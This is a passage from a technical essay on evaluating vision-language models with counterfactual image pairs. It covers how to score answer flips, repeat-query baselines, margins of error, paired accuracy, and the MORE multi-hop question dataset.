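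CHR doesn't use pairs, because Xu and colleagues ask about the bear only after painting it in. A model that tends to say "no" will therefore do badly on it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to be such a model, since on the original photographs it was right about 97.6% of the absent objects but only 70.0% of the context objects. Its high CHR may thus have little to do with unusual surroundings. A tendency to say "no" doesn't explain the result for InternVL2.5-8B, which wrongly reported absent objects more than a quarter of the time and still missed 29.3% of the painted-in ones. Asking about the bear on the original photograph as well would have produced answer-changing pairs and made it easier to tell a tendency to say "no" from an effect of the surroundings.

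Xu and colleagues caution that painting in an object only approximates an intervention. The new object may blend badly with its surroundings, and the generator may damage the context object. If the generator smudges the skis, a model that stops reporting them is not necessarily relying on a shortcut.

### A checklist for finished pairs

1. Ask people for the correct answer to the edited image. A program knows what edit it requested, which may not be what the editor produced. Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, blanked out the middle of photographs and had an image generator fill it in again. The results often looked plausible, but in one case the caption that a model wrote changed from a man in a blue shirt to a woman in a blue shirt. Automatic judges can help with the sorting. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal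 LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 checks whether the edited image is coherent, whether the new answer is clearly correct and whether everything irrelevant is unchanged, and passes uncertain cases to people. But *EditInspector* (2025) found that leading models of its time were poor judges of edits, and people disagree too. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, had two people judge 128 edits, and they agreed on whether the edit was valid in only 86.7% of cases.

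2. Check that the target is still recognisable. Xu and colleagues cut out the edited region and used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to compare it with the names of the old and new objects. The average score for the new object rose from 20.6 to 27.5, and the score for the old one fell from 26.5 to 22.4. Averages can hide individual failures, so people should look at the low scorers. It also helps to know whether a model can answer the question on the original image. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, report that GPT-5 scored 46.7% on images that contradict common expectations, but it had scored only 78.3% on the ordinary versions, so not all of its errors come from the conflict.

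3. Measure what changed elsewhere in the image. Ding and colleagues accept an edit only if more than 10% of the target region has changed and less than 30% of the rest, which is a lenient limit for the surroundings. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses stricter rules for removed objects: at most 20% of the image may change, and at least half of the changed area must lie on the object.

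4. Report how many pairs the checks rejected, and why. The rules for removed objects let through only 35.5% of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from another. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 110 of 302 candidate images for counting questions survived. Small, separate objects are probably easier to edit than large or tangled ones, so the surviving pairs may not represent the original photographs. Zhu and colleagues also dropped pairs that showed "ceiling behavior", meaning that models found them too easy. That makes a test better at separating models, but it biases an estimate of how often they fail.

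5. Repeat the test with another editing tool. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this for 19 models with a second tool of a very different design, and the main gap between people and models remained. Ding and colleagues found nearly the same scores with two editors (0.61 and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash), while changing the language model that extracted concepts and judged the answers moved them more.

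6. Run a sham edit, in which the same tool processes the image without changing its content. Any flips that follow come from the tool or from randomness in the model's answers.

*Counterfactual Tests* includes a sham edit of this kind. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a photograph, contradicts it or does neither. On 500 items, the editor either removed an object or had instructions to preserve the content, and the model Qwen3.5-9B answered before and after:

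| | Flips after the sham edit | Flips after removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Reasoning step by step first | 8.0% | 13.8% |

The removals clearly had an effect of their own, but the sham edits alone flipped more than a third as many answers as the removals did in the first row, and more than half as many in the second. Subtracting the sham rate from the removal rate gives 5.8 points in both rows, which is only a lower limit on the effect of the missing objects. Under the same assumption as for the tower and its surroundings, the missing objects alone would flip between 5.8% and 9.4% of answers in the first row, and between 5.8% and 13.8% in the second.

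Even this range may make the removals look better than they are. An editor told to preserve everything has no hole to fill, so it may leave fewer traces than one that removes an object. A closer control would be to cut out a patch of bare wall the same size as the object and have the tool fill it with wall again.

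## Scoring a change of answer and estimating its rate

Once the pairs are ready, the experimenter asks the model the question with each image and counts how often the answer changes. This requires a rule for what counts as a change and enough pairs for a reliable estimate. The arithmetic study on which the method is based used two rules, which could give very different results for the same model.

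### Two scores from arithmetic word problems

Stolfo and colleagues released their study in 2022 and published it at the ACL conference in 2023. In *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, Jin (2024) groups its method with those that change a model's input and observe its output, rather than those that inspect the model's internals.

The numbers in a word problem correspond to the image in VQA, because changing them may or may not change the correct answer. In one answer-preserving pair, a school has 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each in the first problem and 65 buildings with 2 each in the second, so the total is 130 classrooms in both. In an answer-changing pair, 87 candies shared among 29 friends (3 each) become 35 candies shared among 5 friends (7 each). Other pairs keep the numbers and change the text.

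Stolfo and colleagues made templates from 437 problems with two numbers and 307 with three. They reworded each problem to end just before the result, which the model had to supply immediately. They limited results to 300 so that each was a single token, the unit of text a model reads and writes. For most models they generated 500 pairs per template for each kind of change. The models they tested are all long out of date. The thirteen main ones ranged from a cut-down GPT-2 to GPT-3 Davinci, which has 175 billion parameters, and they later added three sizes of LLaMA and Alpaca, a model derived from it.

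They scored each pair in two ways. One was the flip indicator, the same 0-or-1 distance as in the formulas for TCE and DCE. The other used the probabilities of the correct results:

```
probability score = ½ × [ (P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′) ]
```

Here *g* and *g′* are the correct results before and after the change. The probability score measures how far the probability of *g* fell, relative to its value after the change, and how far the probability of *g′* rose, relative to its value before the change. If the model reacts correctly, each reference value is the lower of that result's two probabilities.

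Suppose that in the candy problem the probability of "3" falls from 0.04 to 0.01 and the probability of "7" rises from 0.01 to 0.04. Both fractions equal 3, so the probability score is 3. But if "5" is the model's most probable answer both times, with a probability of 0.2, the answer doesn't change and the flip indicator is 0.

By the probability score, the total effect of the numbers was 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Yet both models changed their answers almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. For GPT-NeoX, the two flip rates were 5.2 points apart. The correct result became more probable when it should have, but rarely by enough to change the model's top answer.

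The factor of 1,000 is also partly due to the formula, which has no upper limit. If the probability of the new correct result rises from 0.00001 to 0.01, its fraction is 999, although the model still gives 99% of its probability to wrong results. A few such pairs can dominate an average.

The scores differed in the other direction for the GPT-3 Davinci models. They had the highest direct effects by the probability score but low ones by flip rate, probably because they kept giving the same result with very different degrees of confidence.

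Flips are the better measure of whether a language prior decides the answer, but a poor measure of whether the image has any influence. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 in the probability of "yes" does not change the flip rate. In one of their experiments, the model Qwen3-32B classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender produced a flip rate only 0.7 percentage points higher than rewording the text did, but it clearly shifted the probabilities towards "nurse" when the person became a woman.

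Davinci-003 did best on problems with two numbers, where its direct effect, measured by flip rate, was 0.17. With a third number the flip rate rose to 0.87, so the model solved both problems in at most 13% of these pairs. The model could not write out intermediate steps, so the increase may reflect the difficulty of the sums more than any shortcut.

Stolfo and colleagues also checked whether the effects go along with ability. They counted a model as accurate if the correct result was among its ten most probable ones, and compared templates:

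| What changes | Correlation of accuracy with TCE | Correlation of accuracy with DCE |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.24 | −0.26 |
| Text | 0.49 | −0.36 |

The signs are as expected, but the correlations are modest. They also use the probability score, which is calculated from the probability of the correct result, so some link with accuracy was likely from the start.

Another check was to delete the question from each problem. TCE and DCE then became roughly equal, as they should when a model can only guess, so patterns in the rest of the template can't have produced the difference between them. This check is harder to use in VQA, because a model that sees the Eiffel Tower and a list of countries may well pick France even when the question is deleted.

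### Multiple choice or free text

Chen and colleagues kept only the flip indicator and gave the model four options for each question. Comparing two answers is then trivial, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, because each answer is a single letter. However, the number of options affects the flip rate. A model that picks at random flips on three quarters of pairs with four options and on half of them with two. The options should also be the same for both images and include both correct answers, so that only the image changes.

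Their order matters too. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, put 191 questions about images to the older model LLaVA-1.5 with the options in every possible order, which means 24 orders for a question with four options. They then counted the questions on which the model chose the same content every time:

| Format | Same choice in every order |
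|---|---|
| Options have letters, model picks a letter | 17.3% |
| Options have letters, model scores their text | 46.1% |
| Options have no letters, model scores their text | 61.3% |

*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, also has a strong position bias, although the model's accuracy with the original option order was only 1.1 to 1.5 points above its average with shuffled options.

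If the answer options appear in the same order for both images, a model that always picks option B never changes its answer, so it looks the same as a model that always answers "yellow" from a language prior. Running the pair again with the options reversed distinguishes the two, because only the model with the language prior will give the same answer in both orders.

Shuffling the options between the two images of a pair would be worse, because the new order can cause flips by itself. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), reordering the options changed between 40% and 99% of answers about breast scans. The 99% comes from a model that mostly switched to a newly added filler option such as "none of the above". It is therefore best to keep one order within each pair, vary it from pair to pair, and compare the text of the chosen options instead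 of their letters.

Free-text answers avoid these problems, but someone must decide whether "United Kingdom", "UK" and "England" are the same answer. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) uses questions with short answers and ignores differences in capitals, spaces and final full stops. This method still counts "UK" and "United Kingdom" as different answers, so many researchers use a language model to judge whether two answers match.

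Such judges are good at comparing an answer with a reference. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a program first looked for an exact match and passed the remaining answers to Gemini 3.1 Pro. People agreed with the verdicts on more than 95% of answers in each of six test runs. But a flip rate requires comparing a model's two answers with each other, and both may be wrong. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) used judges for a closer but harder task, scoring how well five answers from a vision model agreed in meaning. The judges gave the same score as people in 66% of cases and came within one point in 91%.

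Even a small error rate matters when flips are rare. Suppose a judge gets 4% of comparisons wrong in either direction. A true flip rate of 80% then comes out as 77.6%, which is close enough, but a true rate of 5% comes out as:

```
0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.086
```

The judge has made the model look much less robust than it is, so people should check a sample of the comparisons, especially the supposed flips on answer-preserving pairs.

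### When probabilities are missing or misleading

Computing the probability score requires token probabilities, which many companies don't release. For GPT-3, Stolfo and colleagues could see only the 100 most probable tokens, even after OpenAI raised its usual limit of five. When a correct result dropped off the list after an answer-changing edit, they used the lowest probability on the list instead, which understates the change. Yang and colleagues name Claude as a model whose token probabilities are unavailable to outsiders.

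The probabilities also don't suit models that reason in writing before they answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them only for tests in which the model answers immediately. Once a model has written "the peel is green, so", the probability of the next word mostly reflects the reasoning already written, although a different run might have reached "yellow".

Even without reasoning, a model's most probable first token may not match the answer it writes. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a comparison in which, when the two disagreed, the written answers were more robust to reordering the options. The flip rate can therefore depend on whether the experimenter reads the first-token probabilities or the written answer.

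For reasoning models, the practical alternative is to run the whole query several times and estimate each answer's probability as the share of runs that end in it. If seven of ten runs end in "yellow", its estimated probability is 0.7. This estimate is crude, but it takes the model's reasoning into account.

### Asking the same question twice

Most models choose their words partly at random, so some flips would have happened even if the two images had been identical. To measure how many, the experimenter runs a repeat-query baseline, giving the model the same question and image twice in separate sessions and counting the flips.

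Suppose a model answers "yellow" with probability 0.9 and "green" with probability 0.1. Two runs of the same query disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The flip indicator of Stolfo and colleagues would show no change, because it compares the most probable answers, which are "yellow" both times. Someone who can't see the probabilities can approximate this indicator by running each query five times and taking the most common answer, which here lowers the repeat flip rate from 18% to 1.7%.

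Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and at zero it should always choose the most probable one. But *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) explains that tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change one token and then everything after it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports answers that begin alike and then diverge even with the same random seed.

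Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the model under test. A model that answers "yellow" to a picture of a green banana in 60% of runs and "green" in 40% would always answer "yellow" at temperature zero, and the picture would seem to have no effect on its answer.

The baseline should cover both images of a pair. Suppose the model answers "yellow" with probability 0.6 and "green" with probability 0.4 for the first image, but always answers "yellow" for the second. The answers to the two images differ in 40% of comparisons. Two answers to the first image differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, so a baseline from that image alone would suggest that changing the image made the answers steadier. Two answers to the second image never differ. The average of the two repeat rates is 24%, and changing the image adds 16 points.

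This excess can never be negative if the runs are independent:

```
excess = flip rate between the images − average of the two repeat rates
       = ½ × sum of (p − q)² over all answers
```

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the same answer for the first and second images. The excess is zero only if the model gives every answer the same probability for both images. When computed from measured rates, the excess can still fall below zero by chance.

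The baseline matters most for the DCE. If a model changes its answer on 9% of context changes and 6% of identical repeats, randomness could account for most of its apparent lack of robustness. The same 6% would hardly affect how we interpret a TCE of 80%.

A flip rate above the repeat baseline shows that the edit had some effect, but any other edit might have had the same effect. Yang and colleagues tested this with text by changing the patient's gender or the writing style in medical cases. Of 24 comparisons, 14 showed more change than repeated runs of the same prompt. Only 2 of those 14 also showed more change than a harmless rewording of similar length, though the two tests differed in other ways. On another set of medical questions, changing the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of answers and rewording a sentence flipped 14.1%.

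Harmless changes to an image can also change a model's answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, with sampling turned off. Depending on the model, 4% to 8% of the shifts changed the answer, and 11% to 24% of the pictures had at least one such shift. The five models are no longer current, but it is worth comparing any model's DCE with its rate of changed answers under small shifts, because a DCE of 7% means little if the shifts change the answer just as often.

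### Margins of error

Chen and colleagues estimated each effect from 100 randomly chosen samples. For a flip rate *p* on *n* independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is:

```
margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

With 100 pairs and an observed rate of 0.5, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.05, or about 0.1, so a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 would fit the result.

| Pairs | Margin at a rate of 0.5 | Margin at a rate of 0.1 |
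|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |

Differences between rates are less certain than the rates themselves. Suppose a model flips on 0.8 of 100 answer-changing pairs and on 0.6 of 100 separate answer-preserving pairs. The margin for the difference is:

```
1.96 × √( 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 ) ≈ 0.12
```

The 20-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 8 to 32 points.

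Suppose two models have flip rates of 0.6 and 0.5, each measured on its own 100 pairs. The margin of error for the difference is almost 14 points, more than the 10 points between them, so we can't tell from the test which model flips more. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 190 pairs per model. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points would take about 385 pairs per model.

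Testing both models on the same pairs can greatly reduce the margin of error on the difference between their flip rates. The margin then depends on how many pairs flip only one of the models. If the first model flips alone on 12 of the 100 pairs and the second alone on 2, the difference is still 10 points but its margin is only 7. If they flip alone on 30 and 20 pairs, the margin is almost 14 points again. Readers can't work out these counts from the two overall rates, so researchers should publish the result for every pair.

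Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with a programming test of 164 tasks. The standard error of the difference between two models falls from about 6 points to 4 when both do the same tasks, and to 1 or 2 when each task's score is also averaged over many attempts.

The simple margin fails for rates near 0 or 1. If a model never flips on 100 answer-preserving pairs, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the true flip rate were certain to be zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is 0% to 3.7% for zero flips in 100 pairs.

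### Many pairs from one question

These margins assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a question may not be. If a test has ten pairs of images for each question and the model has a strong prior about bananas, most of the ten banana pairs will come out the same way, and the tenth will add little to the first nine.

Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

```
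design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

Here *m* is the number of pairs per question, and ρ measures how alike the results for one question are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different questions) to 1 (identical). With ten pairs per question and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 100 pairs give only as much precision as 27 independent pairs, and the margin of error at a rate of 0.5 grows from 10 percentage points to 19.

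Measured values of ρ vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found about 0.74 for arithmetic problems that differed only in details such as their numbers, but a median of 0.034 for programming tasks from the same software project. In the arithmetic test, the standard deviation of a score from 100 problems was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

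A large number of pairs can provide much less information than its size suggests. Stolfo and colleagues used 437 templates with 500 pairs each, giving 218,500 pairs for a single kind of change. If ρ was as low as 0.1, these provided as much information as about 4,300 independent pairs. Ten times as many pairs per template would have raised this only to about 4,360, so adding new templates would have helped far more.

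One way to get accurate margins of error is to repeatedly draw whole questions at random, with all their pairs, and measure how much the flip rate varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for questions with several wordings. But the method works poorly with few questions. When Qiu applied it to ten templates, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. To address this, Qiu estimates ρ beforehand from other questions or earlier results.

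Images can link pairs in the same way. If one photograph of The Shard appears in twenty pairs and the model fails to recognise the tower, that mistake affects all twenty pairs. The experimenter should also average repeated runs of a pair and count the pair once, because rerunning a pair does not create a new one.

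## Reading sensitivity and robustness together

Chen and colleagues interpret a high TCE as sensitivity and a low DCE as robustness. Neither number means much without the other, and a model can get ideal values for both without answering a single question correctly. This is easiest to see with hypothetical models that each follow one fixed rule, because their flip rates can be calculated by arithmetic.

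For the question "Which country is this building in?", with the same four answer options for both images in a pair, TCE is the flip rate when the Eiffel Tower replaces The Shard, and DCE is the flip rate when The Shard at night replaces The Shard by day.

| What the model does | TCE | DCE | Accuracy | Assumption about the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every picture correctly | 1 | 0 | 100% | They include both correct answers |
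| Answers from the question alone | 0 | 0 | 25% | They are the same for both images, and each is correct equally often |
| Guesses at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% | There are four, and the model picks afresh each time |
| Follows the background | 1 | 1 | 25% | The two backgrounds in a pair suggest different options, unrelated to the correct ones |
| Names the object instead of answering | 1 | 0 | 0% | They include both objects' names, which are never correct |

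A model that uses only the question might answer "France" for every building, so its DCE would be perfect. Its TCE would rise above 0 if the second image came with new options that left out "France", because the model would have to change its answer.

The random guesser's TCE of 0.75 is not evidence of good sensitivity, because its DCE is just as high. Its repeat-query baseline is also 0.75, so neither kind of image change adds any flips. The model that follows the background has an even higher TCE. Its accuracy on answer-changing pairs would be far above 25% if British buildings usually stood under grey skies and French ones under blue. On answer-preserving pairs, its accuracy could never exceed 50%, because it gives two different answers and only one is correct.

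The last row is the hardest case for the method. With the options "United Kingdom", "France", "The Shard" and "Eiffel Tower", a model that always names the building has the same TCE and DCE as one that reads every picture correctly. The case is plausible, since Chen and colleagues include the pictured object's name among the options in MORE, where every model they tested scored below 25% without their added reasoning tools.

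High accuracy doesn't guarantee a low DCE either. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) slightly lightened or darkened pictures from a set of science questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had similar accuracy on the original pictures, 93.2% and 91.8%, but the changes flipped 9.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 21.7% of Claude's. Their method searches for changes that cause a flip, so these figures probably overstate the average flip rate.

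### Which number bears on language priors

A strong language prior lowers the image-side TCE, but the other effects can all look ideal. To see this, add the total effect of the question and the direct effect of its wording:

| What the model uses | Image TCE | Context DCE | Question TCE | Wording DCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture and the question, correctly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the question's meaning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
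| Only the question's wording | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the object in the picture | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This table is based on the assumption that different questions suggest different options to the model and that, if the model relies on wording, each rewording of a question also suggests a different option.

The wording DCE measures sensitivity to phrasing. A model that answers "France" to both "Which country is this building in?" and "In what country does this building stand?" scores zero, even if it never uses the picture. Chen and colleagues describe robustness as resistance to language and vision biases, but a low wording DCE can rule out only a language prior that depends on particular phrases. The context DCE measures reliance on the surroundings in the picture, which is a separate problem from a language prior.

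Stability without use of the image also occurs in practice. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that the question was about. This hardly changed the next-token probabilities on 40% to 97% of items, depending on the model and the benchmark. Zhang then tested all six models on 83 items where blurring had little effect on Qwen3-VL-8B. The image encoders registered the blur, since a simple classifier could tell blurred from clean pictures 72% to 79% of the time from each encoder's output, but the models' most probable token changed on only 2% to 11% of the items.

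This would count as robustness in a DCE test, but it doesn't prove that the models relied on language priors, because a blurred object may still be recognisable. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B had an accuracy of about 90% on the fifth of items where blurring had the least effect.

### A model with several habits

Actual models probably mix these habits. Suppose a model reads the picture correctly on 50% of questions, answers 30% from its prior and guesses on the other 20%:

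```
TCE = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65
DCE = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15

TCE − DCE = 0.50
```

Guessing adds 0.15 to both the total and direct effects, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The language prior adds nothing to either effect. The difference therefore equals the share of questions on which the model uses the picture. Stolfo and colleagues also use the difference between the two effects to compare models.

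The calculation assumes that both kinds of pair contain the same mix of questions, that the model never just names the object, and that it has the same habit for both images in a pair. (Following the background would do no harm here, because it adds equally to both effects.)

The assumption about having the same habit for both images is the least realistic. A model may recognise The Shard by day and fail to recognise it at night. Suppose it recognises each image with a probability of 0.5, independently of the other image, and otherwise falls back on a prior that is wrong for both:

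| Images the model recognises | Share of pairs | Flip if the correct answer changes? | Flip if it stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| One | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | 0.25 | No | No |

The TCE is now 0.75 and the DCE 0.50. The difference is only 0.25, even though the model reads half of all images correctly. The high DCE is also misleading, because this model ignores the background. Its answer changes when it reads one picture but falls back on its prior for the other, so a language prior can raise the DCE when the model relies on it only some of the time.

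### Paired accuracy

A flip rate counts every change of answer on an answer-changing pair as sensitivity, including a change from one wrong answer to another. Paired accuracy excludes such changes because it is the share of pairs on which the model answers correctly for both images. As with the pairs in VQA v2, a model that ignores the image scores zero on answer-changing pairs unless it guesses at random. Its ordinary accuracy can be higher. When *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) replaced the pictures in a two-option test with plain grey ones, five models each scored exactly 50% but got no pairs right.

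The imaginary model that names objects also scores zero. The random guesser gets one pair in 16 right, and the model that follows unrelated backgrounds gets one answer-changing pair in 12 right. If the backgrounds instead correlate with the correct answers, the model that follows backgrounds can reach 100% on answer-changing pairs. Paired accuracy on answer-preserving pairs is therefore needed too, because this model scores zero on them.

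Paired accuracy also helps when a model mixes strategies. Suppose the model that read 50% of questions now reads only 30%, and names the object on the 20% it no longer reads. Its TCE and DCE are still 0.65 and 0.15, but its paired accuracy on answer-changing pairs falls from about 51% to 31%. Paired accuracy is zero both for a model that always answers "France" and for one that always names the building, so the flip rate is still useful for explaining a low score.

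With only two options, a model that changes its answer between the images in such a pair is either right on both or wrong on both. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026), a test of whether images are real or fake, reports these outcomes separately. *NaturalBench* (2024) is stricter and awards a point only if a model correctly answers two questions about each of two images.

Both images must count because a model can easily improve on one kind while getting worse on the other. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), a test with medical images, telling GPT-5 to expect unusual anatomy raised its accuracy on unusual images from 44% to 95% but lowered its accuracy on typical images from 80% to 42%. If each typical image had been paired with an unusual one, GPT-5 could have been right on both in at most 44% of pairs without the instruction and 42% with it.

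Zhu and colleagues report both kinds of flip for five models from 2025 and 2026. They compared edits that changed the correct answer with edits of the same size in irrelevant parts of the picture:

| Model | Flips when the answer changes | Flips when it stays the same | Difference | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96% | 2% | 94 | 80.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 40% | 41 | 45.3% |
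| GLM-4.6V | 77% | 18% | 59 | 38.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 76% | 25% | 51 | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 20% | 56 | 26.5% |

By the first column alone, GPT-5-mini comes second, but it also changed its answer after 40% of the edits that should have made no difference. The gap between the two flip rates is a poor guide to how many pairs a model solves. Qwen3-VL-235B has a larger gap than Grok 4.3 and about half its paired accuracy. (The flip rates come from a separate control experiment, so the comparison is rough.)

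Another of their measures, the collapse rate, is the share of pairs on which a model gives the same answer to both images, counting only pairs where it gets at least one right. Kimi K2.6 has a lower collapse rate than Gemini 3.5 Flash (2.9% versus 7.3%) but solves only 41.6% of all pairs, compared with 81.2%. Its collapse rate may be lower partly because an unreadable answer never counts as a repeat.

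### Do sensitivity and robustness trade off?

A model that reads every picture correctly is both fully sensitive and fully robust, so the two properties are compatible by definition. Research on image classifiers shows that training can still bring them into conflict.

A common way to make a classifier robust is to train it to keep its answer under any change below a certain size, measured in pixel values. But changing just 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small edits of this kind and kept the ones that changed which digit people saw. When the edits altered only a few pixels, an ordinary classifier agreed with people on 80% of the images, while five robust ones agreed on 27% to 58%. Another classifier was proven to be at least 87% accurate under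 any change up to a given size, but it agreed with people on only 12% of 50 handmade edits within that size. The proof was valid, but it relied on the assumption that the original digit was still the correct answer after the edit.

The problem is using size to decide which changes the classifier should ignore. Changing a few pixels can turn one digit into another, while shifting the whole digit sideways changes many pixels and leaves it the same. Any limit on size will be too loose for some changes or too strict for others. When Tramèr and colleagues also trained classifiers on shifted and rotated digits, the classifiers' labels matched people's more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary classifier.

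A classifier can also have both faults at once. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that can also run in reverse. This let them combine the values that decide the label of photograph A with all the other values from photograph B. The result looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities across 1,000 classes as it gave A. Tiny, meaningless changes are also well known to flip such networks' answers. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the usual training objective, which does not reward a network for using more evidence once a few cues predict the label.

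In VQA, a change should affect the model's answer only if it changes the correct answer, so training can reward both sensitivity and robustness. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on drawings of labelled points, with questions such as "What is the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point?" Some pairs of drawings had different correct answers and others had the same one. On new drawings with more points, accuracy on a mix of both kinds rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. If the mix was even, as in the training data, the trained model must have been right on at least 75% of each kind. A shorter run on grey canvases produced almost none of the gain that real drawings gave in the same number of steps, so the improvement came from learning to use the picture. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) similarly trains robot-control models with separate objectives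 for ignoring irrelevant changes and responding to relevant ones.

Comparisons between finished models don't suggest a general trade-off either. Qwen3.6-Plus was the best of the five models in the table at both changing and keeping its answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that a model is more likely to be right on a question when its answer survives harmless changes.

An apparent trade-off between sensitivity and robustness may sometimes be only a change in how a model fails. Stolfo and colleagues found that Alpaca had a lower TCE and a lower DCE than LLaMA 7B, the model it derives from, and concluded that it had gained robustness but lost sensitivity. But the gap between the two effects was almost the same, at 9.0 points for LLaMA and 9.5 for Alpaca. The same pattern would appear if Alpaca solved about as many problems as LLaMA and, on the rest, more often repeated a habitual answer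 instead of guessing.

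## What the method found: the MORE study

Chen and colleagues found that both effects were high in models from 2023 and 2024. The models often changed their answers when the correct answer changed, but also when it stayed the same. Most of their answers were wrong. In the final version of the study, they chose the correct answer from four options less often than they would have by guessing at random. The interpretation of the effects therefore depends on the questions and their answer options.

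### The dataset

MORE contains 12,000 questions about photographs, split into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. Answering one takes two or three steps through a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. AI45Lab's *MORE*, the public data repository, includes a picture of a Dornier aircraft with the question "Where is the headquarters location of the parent organization of this aircraft?" The model has to recognise the Dornier, recall that the parent company was Daimler-Benz, and then recall that Daimler-Benz had its headquarters in Stuttgart.

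Each of the four options has a role (the spelling is the dataset's own):

| Option | Role |
|---|---|
| stuttgard | The correct answer |
| Toulouse, France | The language option, a guess that a model made from the question alone |
| Dornier Flugzeugwerke | The vision option, which names what the picture shows |
| manzell | The misleading option, a place connected with Dornier itself and not with its parent company |

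Toulouse is a sensible guess for anyone who can't see the picture, because Airbus is based there. A model with a strong language prior should pick Toulouse, and one with a strong vision bias should pick the company's name.

Some of the questions are poorly worded. An aircraft has no parent organisation, so the model must first interpret "this aircraft" as meaning its maker. Some wrong answers may come from such unclear wording.

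The options also differ in capitalisation. A test question asks for the body of water next to the place where a building's architect died, and the options are "Palace of Justice, Bucharest", "izvorul oticului river", "river seine" and "Lake Zurich". In both examples, two options have capital letters and two don't, and "stuttgard" is one of the two without. Two records are too few to show how common this is. If it is common, a model might prefer "Toulouse, France" to "stuttgard" partly because it looks more like a proper answer, and the choice would be mistaken for a language prior. A model trained on the 10,000 training questions could instead learn to discard the capitalised options and guess between the other two, which would score 50% without using the images.

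### Four interventions and a problem with the options

Chen and colleagues made four kinds of change, with 100 samples for each:

| Change | For the Dornier question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, photo of another entity | A Boeing replaces the Dornier | TCE of the image |
| Same question, another photo of the same entity | The Dornier appears at another airfield | DCE of the context |
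| Same photo, another question | The new question asks for the founder of the company | TCE of the question |
| Same photo, reworded question | "In which city is this aircraft's parent company based?" | DCE of the wording |

The image TCE depends heavily on which options accompany the photograph of the Boeing. Each record in MORE has one photograph and one set of options, so the records don't show whether the options changed along with the photograph.

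If the options stayed the same, they probably didn't include the correct answer for the Boeing. A model that recognised the aircraft and knew where the company was based would have had no correct option to switch to. It might have picked Toulouse or stayed with Stuttgart, and neither choice would be much evidence of how sensitive it was.

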